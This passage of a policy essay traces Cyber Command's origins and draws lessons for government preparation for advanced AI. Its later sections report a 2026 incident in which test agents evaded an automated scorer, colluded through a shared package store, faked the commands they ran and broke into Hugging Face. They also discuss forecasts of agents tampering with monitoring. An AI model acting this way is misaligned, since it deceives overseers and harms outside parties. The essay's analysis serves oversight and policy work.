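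A different secretary might also have put the command somewhere else in the hierarchy. If he had accepted the December panel's advice, he would have removed cyber from Strategic Command. He might then have made it a full combatant command, which it did not become until 2018, or placed it under another headquarters. Fort Meade would still have been the likely location. If Gates had signed the November order before leaving, his successor would have found NSA's director already running both halves and would probably have let him continue.

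## How the champions' interests shaped what was built

Every defense secretary since Gates has left NSA's director in charge of Cyber Command. The arrangement began partly because Strategic Command was short of staff, but it greatly benefited NSA, whose leaders had pressed for a larger role in network warfare. The evidence suggests that champions sped up the reorganization and also shaped it to favor their own organizations, mostly by influencing who leads the command and which kinds of work earn respect there.

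### One officer, two jobs

Alexander defended the dual hat by citing speed and NSA's skilled workforce. His critics worried about which organization's habits would dominate. The Washington Times (2009) reported that intelligence agencies, above all NSA, already received most of the nearly $18 billion the United States spent each year on cyber operations. Edward Timperlake, a former Pentagon technology official, thought they "should not be in command of all things cyber." John Wheeler, a former Air Force adviser, admired Alexander but wanted his headquarters in another state, away from NSA, because "Intel persons are not war fighters."

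The two jobs sometimes conflict. A spy agency wants to stay hidden inside a foreign network for years, while a military commander may want to disable that network today, which would reveal the agency's access. An officer who holds both posts can resolve the conflict quickly, but outsiders may never hear the losing side's argument.

There was a similar conflict within NSA. *What Will Our Cybersecurity Apparatus Look Like?* (Arkedis, 2010) called Alexander about the best-qualified senior officer for the job but questioned the structure around him. It quoted a proposal by the journalist Noah Shachtman to break up NSA, because one half wanted to exploit software flaws and the other half wanted to repair them. Putting an attack command next to NSA increased demand for the first half's work.

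Officials meant the dual hat to be temporary, according to Lisbeth Perez of the news site MeriTalk. Congress later barred a split until Cyber Command had the systems and tools to operate alone. President Trump tried to end the arrangement in the last weeks of his first term, and his advisers considered trying again before his second. The Record's *Cyber Command, NSA to remain under single leader* reported that they had given up by autumn 2025. Senior officials thought separating Cyber Command and the NSA would take up to three years, and fully rebuilding them another three.

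Most of the evidence that the dual hat works comes from people inside the system. In 2022 the secretary of defense and the DNI sponsored a study of the arrangement. According to the Congressional Research Service, General Timothy Haugh, who later led both the NSA and Cyber Command, said the study had found that separate leaders would make protecting the country "more costly and less decisive." In April 2026 his successor, General Joshua Rudd, told senators that the arrangement let him make decisions "at the speed of war." These officials have seen classified operations that outsiders haven't, so their view deserves weight, but they also had a personal stake in keeping both posts.

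The arrangement also has a drawback that its early critics did not emphasize. When the Trump administration fired Haugh without explanation in April 2025, both organizations lost their leader and went eleven months without a permanent replacement. The administration passed over the acting head, Lieutenant General William Hartman, and chose Rudd, who had spent much of his career in special operations and had little cyber experience. The Senate confirmed him 71 to 29 in March 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Cyber Command, engaged in war with Iran, gets new commander* (2026).

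Rudd, a special forces officer, now runs NSA, the country's largest electronic spy agency, whereas the critics of 2009 had feared that intelligence officers would run a fighting command. In September 2026 he began reorganizing NSA into five centers, including one for combat support, to get intelligence to battlefields faster. Matishak (2026), in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*, reports that the effect on Cyber Command is still unclear. The dual hat seems to let either organization reshape the other, depending on who holds the two posts.

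### The price of opening early

Cyber Command opened with little more than half the posts that planners expected its headquarters to need two years later. Admiral Michael Rogers, who succeeded Alexander in 2014, told Congress the following year that his predecessors had built the command by "cutting manning to the bone." As Warner recounts, Rogers thought the command had suitable authorities but had sacrificed support staff and basic infrastructure in order to field operators quickly. After he retired, he still considered the nation's cyber structures "suboptimal," according to Pomerleau (2018), in *Is the US where it needs to be on cyber?*

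A slower start would not have fully solved the staffing shortage. Alexander told Congress in 2012 that the military was "critically short" of skilled people, and private companies wanted the same people. But the thinly staffed command borrowed people, equipment and money from NSA, and the more it relied on them, the harder it became to separate the two organizations. The dual hat was a way to help a young organization in 2010, but by 2025 the difficulty of undoing it was one of the main reasons for keeping it. The champions' haste therefore helped keep their design in place, though they may not have planned this.

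Haste may also have produced misleading statistics. The Pentagon declared all 133 of its operational teams fully capable in 2018. Several officers disputed this, saying the command had moved the same qualified people from team to team to make each look complete when its turn came. *United States Cyber Force* (2024), published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, includes their accounts and draws on interviews with more than 75 current and retired officers. The foundation withheld their names and was arguing for a new military service, so outsiders can't easily check how typical these officers were. However, General Paul Nakasone, then head of Cyber Command, said in December 2023 that every option was open "except the status quo."

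### Should cyber have its own service?

The proposed remedy is a Cyber Force, a separate service that would recruit, train and equip people for Cyber Command to use. *The US military is not organized for cyber war* (Lonergan and Montgomery, 2026) argues that cyber will never come first for the Army or the Navy, because the Army has to build land power and the Navy has to build fleets. Erica Lonergan also found, with Jack Snyder, that the Army's cyber branch struggled to keep the people it trained.

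In June 2026 a commission run by the foundation and the Center for Strategic and International Studies published a detailed plan. Stassis (2026) reports in *Creating a separate Cyber Force would require $10 billion* that the new service would need at least 20,000 active-duty members, up to 5,000 National Guard members and 6,000 civilians. It would cost $10 billion to $11 billion to set up, although the Pentagon already spends that money on cyber work elsewhere. All its uniformed members would be commissioned or warrant officers. Warrant officers are usually technical specialists, so the plan could suit people who want to spend a career writing code.

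The foundation's 2024 study had suggested an initial force of about 10,000. Some of the difference may reflect whom each estimate counted, but it also suggests that nobody knows very precisely how large the service would need to be.

The main objections to a separate cyber service are that it would disrupt existing teams and distance cyber specialists from other forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Analysis of a Potential Cyber Military Service* (2026) cites estimates that the service would cost up to $20 billion a year to run and take up to 18 months to begin work. Infantry divisions and fleets might have to wait for help from specialists who no longer belonged to their service. Some former Cyber Command officials also think the existing teams adapt well and that a reorganization would weaken them at a dangerous time.

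Both sides have institutional interests. The commission's organizers asked it how to build a new service, not whether to build one, and the foundation had already said the country needed one. Rudd urged caution about creating a new service before his confirmation, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CYBERCOM Nominee Cautions Against Creating Cyber Force, Splitting Off NSA* reported. He now leads the command that would have to hand over most of its responsibility for developing cyber forces to that service. These interests are a good reason to want an outside assessment, though they don't settle who is right. The Senate Armed Services Committee rejected a Cyber Force by 14 votes to 13 in June 2026, mainly because opponents wanted to wait for a study by the National Academies, according to The Record's *Cyber Force not included in Senate defense policy roadmap*.

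### Which work counts as fighting

Rebecca Slayton found that the military came to treat some network specialists as warriors and others as support staff. Attacking networks, detecting intruders and responding to break-ins gained the status of warfighting fairly easily, but updating software, managing passwords and configuring machines did not. The first set of tasks had developed in signals intelligence units, which intercept communications, while the second belonged mostly to communications units.

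This is roughly what we would expect if champions favored the work they knew. McConnell, Minihan, Hayden and Alexander all came from intelligence, and none had made a career of keeping military networks running. But the gap might have appeared under other leaders too. Stopping an intruder looks like combat even to an officer who knows nothing about computers, because the intruder is an opponent who reacts and adapts, while installing an update doesn't look like combat no matter how much depends on it.

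Military doctrine does not formally rank these jobs, and it even includes a warning that maintenance "cannot be considered routine," because most other missions depend on it. The headquarters responsible for the Pentagon's networks, officially abbreviated DODIN, adopted the slogan "Fight the DODIN," probably because people did not already regard its work as fighting.

The gap matters because neglected maintenance causes many security problems, as the Pentagon found in its 1997 exercise and its 2015 review of incidents. When talented officers avoid this work because it hurts their chances of promotion, networks are easier to attack.

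The Pentagon did put people and money into defense. Of the original 133 teams, 68 were protection teams, which mainly defend military networks and priority missions. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2027 includes $12.1 billion for cybersecurity and $7.7 billion for cyberspace operations. The difference in prestige between offense and defense is clearer than any difference in money. According to the foundation, the 133 teams contain less than 3 percent of the people in the military's cyberspace operations forces. Most of the others run networks or provide conventional security and technical support.

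The gap has narrowed somewhat. The force that tracks and confronts foreign hackers became a sub-unified command in 2022, and the headquarters that runs and defends the Pentagon's networks became one in 2025. But officials still dispute where operations end and maintenance begins. In 2026 the Pentagon's chief information officer and its assistant secretary for cyber policy both claimed responsibility for cyber operations, and the information officer equated those operations with cybersecurity as a whole. The Senate committee's bill would put a single under secretary in charge of both areas.

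A Cyber Force could make the division permanent. Lonergan and Montgomery want it to concentrate on offensive and defensive operations and leave the existing services to run and secure their own networks. This would keep the new service small, and the existing services have good reasons to look after networks they depend on. But the new service would have the specialists with the best pay and promotion prospects, while most of the maintenance would stay with services that have never rewarded it well.

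### Did the champions exaggerate the danger?

In 2012 Leon Panetta, Gates's successor, warned that a coordinated attack on critical infrastructure "could be a cyber Pearl Harbor." Late that year his deputy approved the 133 teams, whose staff a leading congressman called "enormous." Skeptics saw a familiar pattern in which officials described a catastrophe, kept the evidence secret and asked for more people and money. Jerry Brito and Tate Watkins, researchers at George Mason University, had made this charge at length in 2011, comparing the officials' warnings to the government's case for invading Iraq.

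Mike McConnell is the clearest example of a champion with a possible private interest. He worked at Booz Allen Hamilton between his two government posts and returned in 2009. The firm earned nearly all its revenue from the federal government and sold it cybersecurity services. In February 2010 McConnell wrote in the Washington Post that the United States was fighting a cyberwar and losing it. A few days later Howard Schmidt, President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, told Wired that there was no cyberwar and called the metaphor terrible. Schmidt was not indifferent to the danger, since he had earlier defended Richard Clarke against the charge of exaggeration.

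McConnell's defenders can make a strong case that he was not motivated by profit, because he set up NSA's information warfare unit before he had ever worked for a contractor. Henry Paulson, who had no stake in the company, shared McConnell's fear of an attack on a large bank. Most people who understood network attack worked for the government or for companies that sold to it, so ignoring everyone with an interest would have excluded most of the experts.

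The champions were right that foreign hackers could get into important systems. Panetta said in 2012 that intruders had already reached the control systems of some American infrastructure, and Hartman told the Senate in 2025 that China had persistent access to such systems, ready for use in a crisis. Both men had an interest in making these claims. The champions' record in predicting the consequences is much weaker, since nothing like the paralysis Panetta described has happened. That could be because governments deterred or blocked such attacks, or because causing lasting damage is harder than breaking in.

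Officials can also misjudge a technology when they have no hope of profiting from it. *Bureaucracy and Cyber Coercion* (Demarest, Jost and Schub 2024) reports a survey experiment on how useful officials inside Cyber Command thought cyber and conventional weapons were for coercion, meaning the use of threats or force to make an opponent change its behavior. There was no statistically significant difference in how the officials assessed the two kinds of weapon, either for coercive power or for battlefield effects.

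When Demarest and colleagues repeated the study on members of the public, they found that the officials were more optimistic than the public about coercion, whichever kind of weapon was used. They attributed the difference to organizational culture and found that neither the officials' narrow interests nor their technical expertise explained it. If the officials had simply been promoting cyber weapons, we would expect them to have rated those weapons above bombs and missiles.

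The finding makes the champions look more sincere, but it isn't very reassuring. A president can discount advice from someone seeking a contract, but it is harder to notice a belief that all the advisers share. The comparison with the public also doesn't show how much of the optimism is particular to Cyber Command, since infantry officers might have given similar answers. The study looked at a command that already existed, so it is only indirect evidence of what Alexander or McConnell believed in 2008.

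### What the Snowden disclosures cost

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing secret NSA documents from Edward Snowden, a Booz Allen employee who had been working at an agency site in Hawaii. The documents showed that NSA was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans. They also included Obama's classified directive on cyber operations, which told officials to draw up a list of possible foreign targets.

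The dual hat made this a problem for Cyber Command as well. Alexander had been asking Congress and private companies to trust the military to help protect civilian networks, and now he had to defend the surveillance too. His 2010 argument that NSA's strict rules would protect privacy became much harder to make. Later reports that the agency had worked to weaken commercial encryption supported Shachtman's complaint that one half of NSA was undermining the other.

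Obama appointed a five-member group, including Richard Clarke, to review the government's surveillance. In December 2013 the group recommended giving NSA and Cyber Command separate leaders and moving most of NSA's defensive arm into a new agency. The White House had already decided to keep one person in charge of both organizations. In 2016 NSA merged its offensive and defensive organizations, roughly the opposite of what the group had advised. Many current and former officials now consider the merger a failure.

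Snowden's disclosures did Cyber Command little measurable harm. It went on building its teams, and Congress authorized its promotion to a full combatant command three years later. The greater harm was probably to cooperation from technology companies, which had to show foreign customers that they weren't helping NSA. Snowden would have damaged NSA's reputation however the military had organized its cyber forces, but a command with its own leader and headquarters could have distanced itself from the scandal more easily.

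### What outlasted the champions

The champions succeeded by the test of institutionalization. Alexander retired in 2014, and none of the seven officials has since held a government post with authority over the command, but it has grown, risen in rank and acquired wider powers over budgets and purchasing than most combatant commands have. In January 2026 it supported the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

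Their choice of location and leadership has also lasted, partly because Congress set conditions on a split. Some older parts of NSA have been just as durable. In July 2026 the agency restored the name Tailored Access Operations to its hacking unit, having dropped it after the 2016 merger. *NSA revives 'Tailored Access Operations' name for elite hacking unit* (Matishak, 2026) traces the unit's roots to the early 1990s, around the time McConnell was director. A former employee attributed the change partly to nostalgia for the unit's best years.

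Cyber specialists' careers look less secure by Rosen's test of whether they can rise to senior command. Hartman had led the force that confronts foreign hackers, but the administration chose Rudd to lead Cyber Command. Lieutenant General Lorna Mahlock, who had also led that force, became Rudd's deputy.

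## What each account implies for taking advanced AI seriously

The military's cyber units lasted because they gained staff, money and legal standing, so these are sensible things to look for in a government's response to advanced AI. A government that takes AI seriously would put a named official in charge and give that person authority over the people who build or run the systems. The work would have its own budget, and technical staff could make a career of it. Officials would also plan for AI far more capable than today's, because institutions take years to build.

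Outsiders can check most of these signs, but they also need to ask whether the effort is meant to acquire AI or to prepare for its dangers. Acquiring AI means buying it, adapting it and getting troops to use it. Preparing for its dangers means being ready for AI systems to fail in combat, be stolen by a foreign government, or act against their operators' instructions. A department can be very good at acquiring AI and still neglect to prepare for its dangers.

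### What the Pentagon is building

The Pentagon is serious about acquiring AI. In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth sent his commanders the Department of War's (2026) strategy for "military AI dominance." The Department of War is the administration's name for the Defense Department. GAO's October 2026 audit, *Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the strategy set new timelines and called for an "AI first" force. Officials told the auditors that the department had reported 378 uses of AI as of February.

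Hegseth also created a "barrier removal SWAT team" that can waive any requirement not written into law and take disputes to the deputy secretary, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. His list of barriers included testing and evaluation. Even so, results may lag behind the memos. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on emerging technology, argues in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* that the department has impressive pilot projects but fails to extend them.

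The Pentagon's main program for making AI safe and trustworthy, called Responsible AI, is much weaker. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office running the program had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026. The program's coordinating council still has no charter, and it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed the gap on other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of the audit, adds that during the gap four parts of the department ran into problems they would have liked to discuss with colleagues.

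The way officials justified the Responsible AI program may have made it easier to neglect. In 2022 they argued that safety would speed up adoption, because troops adopt AI faster when they trust it. That may well be true, and it was a clever way to win over people who cared mainly about speed, but it left the program exposed to a secretary who thinks testing slows adoption. Hegseth's strategy keeps the name "Responsible AI" but changes part of its meaning, which is now supposed to include using models without company usage policies that might limit lawful military applications.

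Filling all ten posts would not prepare the military for transformative AI either, because Responsible AI mostly concerns the tools the military uses now, such as software that picks out targets in images. Congress gave the job of planning for much more capable systems to a separate group.

### What earlier champions left behind

Robert Work, deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, had the authority that Richard Clarke lacked at the White House. In April 2017 he signed a memo creating Project Maven, a team that used AI to find objects in drone video. Air Force Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan ran it, then became the first director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the Pentagon set up in 2018 to spread AI through the services.

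Maven has outlasted the center. GAO still described Maven in its 2026 audit as a flagship project that helps commanders locate objects almost as soon as they appear. The Pentagon closed the center in 2022 and folded its work into a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. That office reported directly to the deputy secretary until August 2025, when the department moved it under the official in charge of research and engineering.

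Some analysts warned that moving the Pentagon's AI office would reduce its influence. Andrew Mapes, one of the office's leaders, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move let it work much more quickly. Both could be right, since the office is now closer to the people developing technology and further from the official who can overrule the services. The office has also abolished its technology directorate, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s AI office eliminates CTO directorate in pursuit of ‘efficiencies’*.

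In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed its Chief AI Office the Super Intelligence Office. Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reports that the office's mission stayed the same. President Trump has told agencies to use "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the new name is not a sign that anyone there is planning for superhuman systems.

Maven probably lasted because commanders found it useful, much as wartime demand sustained the Army's early network warfare detachment. An office that studies dangers has fewer satisfied users, so it depends more on legal protection or a powerful official who cares about it.

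Work also helped lead the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired. The commission first met in March 2019, with 15 members from technology companies and the national security agencies, as Inside Defense reported. It published its final report in 2021 and closed that October. Its proposals included a steering committee on emerging technology, led by the deputy secretary of defense, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs and a senior intelligence official.

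Schmidt also served on the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of business and science leaders. Washington Technology's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026) credits the board with the AI ethics principles that the Pentagon later adopted. The commission and the board were useful because they wrote proposals that officials could take up later, but neither could make anyone carry them out.

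General Paul Nakasone's contribution has the firmest legal basis. In September 2023, while he led both NSA and Cyber Command, he announced an AI Security Center at NSA. Congress wrote the center into law after he retired. According to Lawfare, the 2026 defense act also tasked the center with writing guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign governments.

The security of AI companies' secrets is a real problem. *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that in September 2026 security researchers used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to hack into OpenAI and reach many of its algorithmic secrets. But companies don't have to follow the center's guidance. The center's task also fits NSA's existing work of protecting secrets from foreign spies, and nobody has clearly given it the job of dealing with an AI system that misbehaves on its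 own.

### A committee on systems that don't exist yet

Congress created a Pentagon steering committee on advanced AI. Senator Mike Rounds proposed one in July 2025 as the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee, in a bill that set the same deadline that later became law (Rounds 2025). Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. By December, Congress had put a version of the committee in the annual defense act under a vaguer name, the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee.

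U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) required the secretary to set up the committee by 1 April 2026 and requires the committee to meet at least every three months. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs lead it, which is close to what the national commission had suggested. The other members include the second-ranking officers of the services and the officials in charge of intelligence, research and the budget.

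They have to write policy for AI "more advanced than any existing" systems, forecast how soon such systems might appear, and assess what rivals are doing. They also have to work out how commanders could override an AI system and what all this would cost. The deputy secretary must send Congress a report by 31 January 2027, and the unclassified part must be public.

The committee does well on two of the five signs: it has named, powerful leaders, and it is supposed to plan for systems far beyond today's. It does poorly on the other three, because Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own in that section, its members all have demanding jobs already, and its authority expires at the end of 2027. It is a reasonable way to get senior officials to think about AGI, but a poor substitute for a permanent organization.

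By early December 2026, there was little public sign of what the committee had done. It may have met without announcing it, so the January report will be better evidence. Senator Jim Banks tried to speed up the committee's work in March, when he wrote to Hegseth asking for a briefing within 60 days (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026).

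Banks asked good questions, such as whether AI could become so capable at AI research that one country gains a lasting lead, and how the United States would notice that China was training a powerful system in a secret data center. But he framed nearly all of them as questions about China, and a committee that followed his list closely could neglect the chance that an American system causes a disaster. Mark Beall tries to correct for this in *DoD & AGI Preparedness* by describing two AI races, of which the rivalry with China is the more familiar.

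### Advice from the champion account

People who want the government to prepare should try to get informed officials into posts that carry authority. The deputy secretary of defense, for example, can create a team with a memo, as Work did, and the director of NSA controls a large technical workforce. An adviser without a budget can help these officials but cannot replace them. They should also brief the people likely to hold those posts next, since nobody knows who will be in office when an opportunity comes.

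Proposals should be ready before an emergency and specific enough to sign. Rounds's bill became law, in amended form, in less than five months, partly because it already listed the duties and a deadline. A proposal for an AI emergency would need to settle the questions that agencies fight over: who can order a company or a command to shut a system down, who gets the logs, and who pays.

Exercises may be the most useful tool, given what Eligible Receiver 97 achieved. In one possible test, a red team would secretly give an AI agent at a military headquarters a goal that conflicts with its users' orders. The staff would have to notice, decide whether to disconnect a system they had come to rely on, and find someone with the authority to do it. The Pentagon would learn how long that takes. An officer can dismiss a forecast about AGI more easily than a record of what happened at his own headquarters.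 However, the test would show only what a system might do with a bad goal, not how likely it is to acquire one.

A serious problem with this advice is that Hegseth is also a champion. He has used his authority, a clear proposal and a team with direct access to the deputy secretary to speed up adoption and weaken some of the checks. The champion account describes how officials get their way, whether or not their aims are good. His team can waive only requirements that are not in law, so anyone who wants testing rules to outlast a hostile secretary should persuade Congress to write them into a statute.

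### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate. Two worked for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

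In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) explains how the agents came to do this. Each agent had a hacking exercise in which it had to use a known flaw in a piece of software to retrieve hidden data, which proved it had succeeded. The agents soon found a way to work out the hidden data without using the flaw. But they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and catch them, so they began looking for ways to fool it.

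About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages, and they posted more than 70,000 messages and files there in under a week. Roughly 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to learn more about the scorer. Some agents risked failing their own exercise so that the group could learn something. In about 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators had, an agent pretended to run one command while running another.

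This was alarming, but it was less clearly a shock to the national security establishment than the Agent.btz infection. The victim was a private company, so no general had to explain why his network had failed. The public also learned about it in stages, first from OpenAI and then from the investigators' report on 26 August.

Gates acted less than three weeks after Agent.btz, but President Trump was not yet persuaded two months after the agents' main activity. PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that on 13 September he accepted that AI needed some regulation but blamed unnamed "negative forces" for the warnings. When leaders of the major AI companies called for a slowdown and federal legislation, he replied that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI.

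### What moved the response?

Two weeks later Trump and several of those companies signed a safety accord. The companies promised safeguards, their own testing and third-party reviews, and the government imposed no new mandates (Basu 2026, *Trump, Big AI go all-in together*). The vice president praised the approach as a way to work with companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The one-page text included no penalties or timeline. Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign.

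Company pressure explains this timing better than the break-in does, because nothing about the break-in had changed since August. The companies' leaders had made a public demand that was awkward to ignore, and the accord was a response that didn't give them the legislation they had asked for. The midterms probably mattered too, since they were five weeks away and Trump's approval was at a record low. Hashim and colleagues cite a poll in which 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The researchers' hack of OpenAI also became public in those two weeks and may have contributed.

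The break-in may still have been an indirect cause. It gave the companies' leaders a vivid example and made their warnings harder to dismiss as marketing. To judge how much difference it made, we would need to know what the leaders were prepared to say before July.

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and the public. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* linked it to his meeting with the companies' leaders the week before. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the force with Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Pentagon research chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director. The force has no legal authority or budget, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026).

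This is formally another coordinator without authority, but its leaders have considerable power in their other jobs. Michael oversees the Pentagon's AI office, and Kupor can influence how agencies hire. Ferguson has opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over agents that escaped their test environments. That investigation is the government action most clearly tied to incidents like the one in July, and it came from an agency that already had legal powers. Investigating METR as well could make outside experts reluctant to help with the next incident.

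Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may let the industry set up a body to regulate itself. By November, the Force had examined attacks by autonomous AI and possible reporting standards for critical industries, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* (2026). So the incidents seem to have shaped the Force's work more than the decision to create it.

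Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies had agreed to deadlines under the accord, committing to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Democrats had won both houses of Congress a month earlier. *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reports that companies had been preparing for that result since at least the start of October. The companies and the White House both had a reason to show that voluntary rules could work, because the new Congress might pass binding ones. This plausibly explains the timing, though officials may simply have needed two months to settle the details.

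An internal Pentagon memo of 30 November, reported by DefenseScoop, calls for an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite the military's drone programs and begin operating by October 2027. The plan has no visible connection to the break-in. It concerns acquisition, and the demand for drones is enough to explain it. We don't know which official pushed hardest for it. The Pentagon is planning a command for autonomous weapons, yet its committee on the most advanced AI is due to expire three months after that command is due to open.

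The events of 2026 partly support the shock account. A serious incident got attention and gave investigators material, but the government acted quickly only where an agency already had powers or where companies were willing. Nobody had a plan for a new safety institution that Trump was ready to sign.

### Advice from the shock account

Officials need to learn about incidents quickly. NSA could respond to Agent.btz within a day largely because the government owned the network and employed the analysts. In 2026 OpenAI owned the logs, and without its cooperation the public might not have learned that the agents had organized themselves.

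METR wants independent experts to investigate serious incidents routinely. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions they would try to answer, including which safeguards were on, whether agents colluded or deceived people, and whether particular training runs had rewarded the behavior. They would also check whether the developer's planned fix addresses the cause. A full investigation could take months, so METR suggests a narrower one first. That seems right, because political attention may fade before a full investigation ends, and officials need basic facts while it lasts.

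A reporting rule is of little use if nobody knows what to do with the report. Officials should plan their responses to likely kinds of incidents in advance. For example, if AI agents escape a test environment, someone needs the authority to order other companies to stop related tests until investigators know whether the same flaw exists there. Officials could draft that order before any escape happens.

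### Waiting for warning shots

In this debate, a warning shot is an incident bad enough to change policy but small enough to recover from. Some people hope that one will come in time, and that governments will respond to it in a way they did not respond to forecasts.

They have some grounds for this. Evidence of real behavior can persuade people whom arguments don't, including some who thought they already understood the danger. Cotra was an experienced AI safety researcher when she began the investigation, yet she lists five things about the incident that she had badly misjudged. For instance, she had assumed that only a few agents were involved and that they wanted answer keys. Engineers can also learn more about where defenses fail from an incident than from any amount of theorizing.

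Cotra thinks it would be dangerous to wait for another incident. The agents in July were trying to fool an automated scorer and made little effort to hide from people. Later agents might hide better, and companies might conceal what they find. She fears that capable agents could soon maintain a secret presence inside an AI company, tamper with its monitoring, and influence the training of newer models. By then governments might depend on those models. She thinks agents will probably be able to maintain a secret presence within about six months, by early 2027.

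Her forecast is much less certain than her account of July. She writes that the incident feels more than halfway to an AI takeover, but nobody knows how to measure that distance. The forecast also depends on each later step in her story happening, and people could interrupt that sequence at several points. One reader of her article doubted that "rogue" was the right word, because the agents may just have been trying very hard to finish their task. Another asked why OpenAI had not run the test on computers with no internet connection.

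Both points are fair. The first is less reassuring than it sounds, because agents that attack an outside company to pass a test are dangerous however we describe their motives. The second suggests an easy precaution. The disagreement also shows why warning shots often achieve less than people hope. People can agree on every fact about an incident and still draw opposite lessons from it, such as slowing down or buying a better firewall.

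The cyber record supports the same conclusion, since the Pentagon's bad security habits persisted through a series of wake-up calls. After repeated incidents that do little damage, people may even conclude that such incidents are survivable. So governments should use a warning shot if one comes, but should not count on getting one. Exercises are a partial substitute, because officials can choose when to hold them and stop when they have learned enough.

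Many officials may already be worried about advanced AI without another shock. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports on a survey of current and former officials, nearly half of whom had served in the Defense Department. Dozens of them put the chance that humans lose control of AI at 10 percent or more. People who answer such surveys are probably more worried than their colleagues, but the result suggests that a lack of concern inside the government is not the only obstacle to action.

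### Careers for people who test AI

The specialist account implies that orders from the top will achieve little unless people with the right skills are there to carry them out. The Pentagon doesn't know how many AI specialists it has. GAO recommended that the department fully define and identify its AI workforce. Officials said in August 2024 that they would do so, but the recommendation remains open. The department was also shrinking while it needed to attract these specialists. Its civilian workforce fell by 82,940 people, or 10.7 percent, between December 2024 and January 2026, according to DefenseScoop (2026), though that figure covers every kind of job and doesn't show how many AI specialists left.

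Congress has created work for such people. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) requires a team under the Pentagon's AI chief to assess the department's AI models, with a 2028 deadline for the major systems. The team ends by 2030. LawAI, a legal research group, counts the standard way of assessing models among the defense act's most notable AI provisions. But a talented engineer might reasonably hesitate to join a temporary team in a department whose secretary lists testing among the barriers to progress.

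The remedy would be a permanent career field for people who test AI systems and try to make them fail. They would need a way to be promoted without moving into general management, which the Army's cyber specialists asked for and mostly did not get. Some should reach ranks high enough to delay a deployment. Otherwise, testing could have as little prestige as network maintenance.

It would also help to mix testers with people commanders already trust, much as John Campbell did when he staffed the first cyber task force. An AI task force might pair an evaluator with an experienced pilot or intelligence officer, who can explain what a failure would mean on a mission.

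Career reform is slow, however, as the Army's cyber specialists found. If AI keeps improving at its recent pace, a career field that the Pentagon designs in 2027 may not produce senior leaders until after the most important decisions have been made. In the short run, the government will have to borrow experts from companies, universities and groups such as METR, under rules about conflicts of interest. Kupor, whose job is hiring, can help with this as a member of the Super Intelligence Force.

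### Where the comparison with cyber breaks down

In the 1990s NSA could test the Pentagon's defenses with its own staff. Today private companies build the most capable AI, and the government can't learn much about an unreleased system unless its developer cooperates. The companies can also refuse government work, as Google did in 2018 when it declined to renew its Project Maven contract after its employees protested.

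A champion has to work differently on AI than on cyber. Gates could order two military headquarters to merge, but a defense secretary worried about an AI company's training methods can't order the company to change them, and has influence mostly as a customer. Hegseth has used that influence to ask for fewer restrictions on military use. He or a successor could use it to require access for testers or better security, and neither would need a vote in Congress.

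Cyber Command deals mainly with foreign hackers, but the July agents belonged to an American company and attacked another company. If the main risk is that a private laboratory loses control of its own system, a military command is probably the wrong institution. A regulator with the power to inspect and to stop a test would fit better, though it would need technical staff as good as the NSA's. It would also face the same fears about government power over private networks that stopped the Pentagon's expansion in 2011.

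Another difference is that AI has changed a great deal in much less time than the Pentagon took to create Cyber Command. According to Hashim and colleagues, Anthropic said in September 2026 that AI already led more than a quarter of its research and development. An assessment of today's models finished in 2028 may describe systems that nobody uses any more. Institutions therefore need general powers, such as the right to test any model above some level of ability, so that Congress doesn't have to rewrite the law for each new technique.

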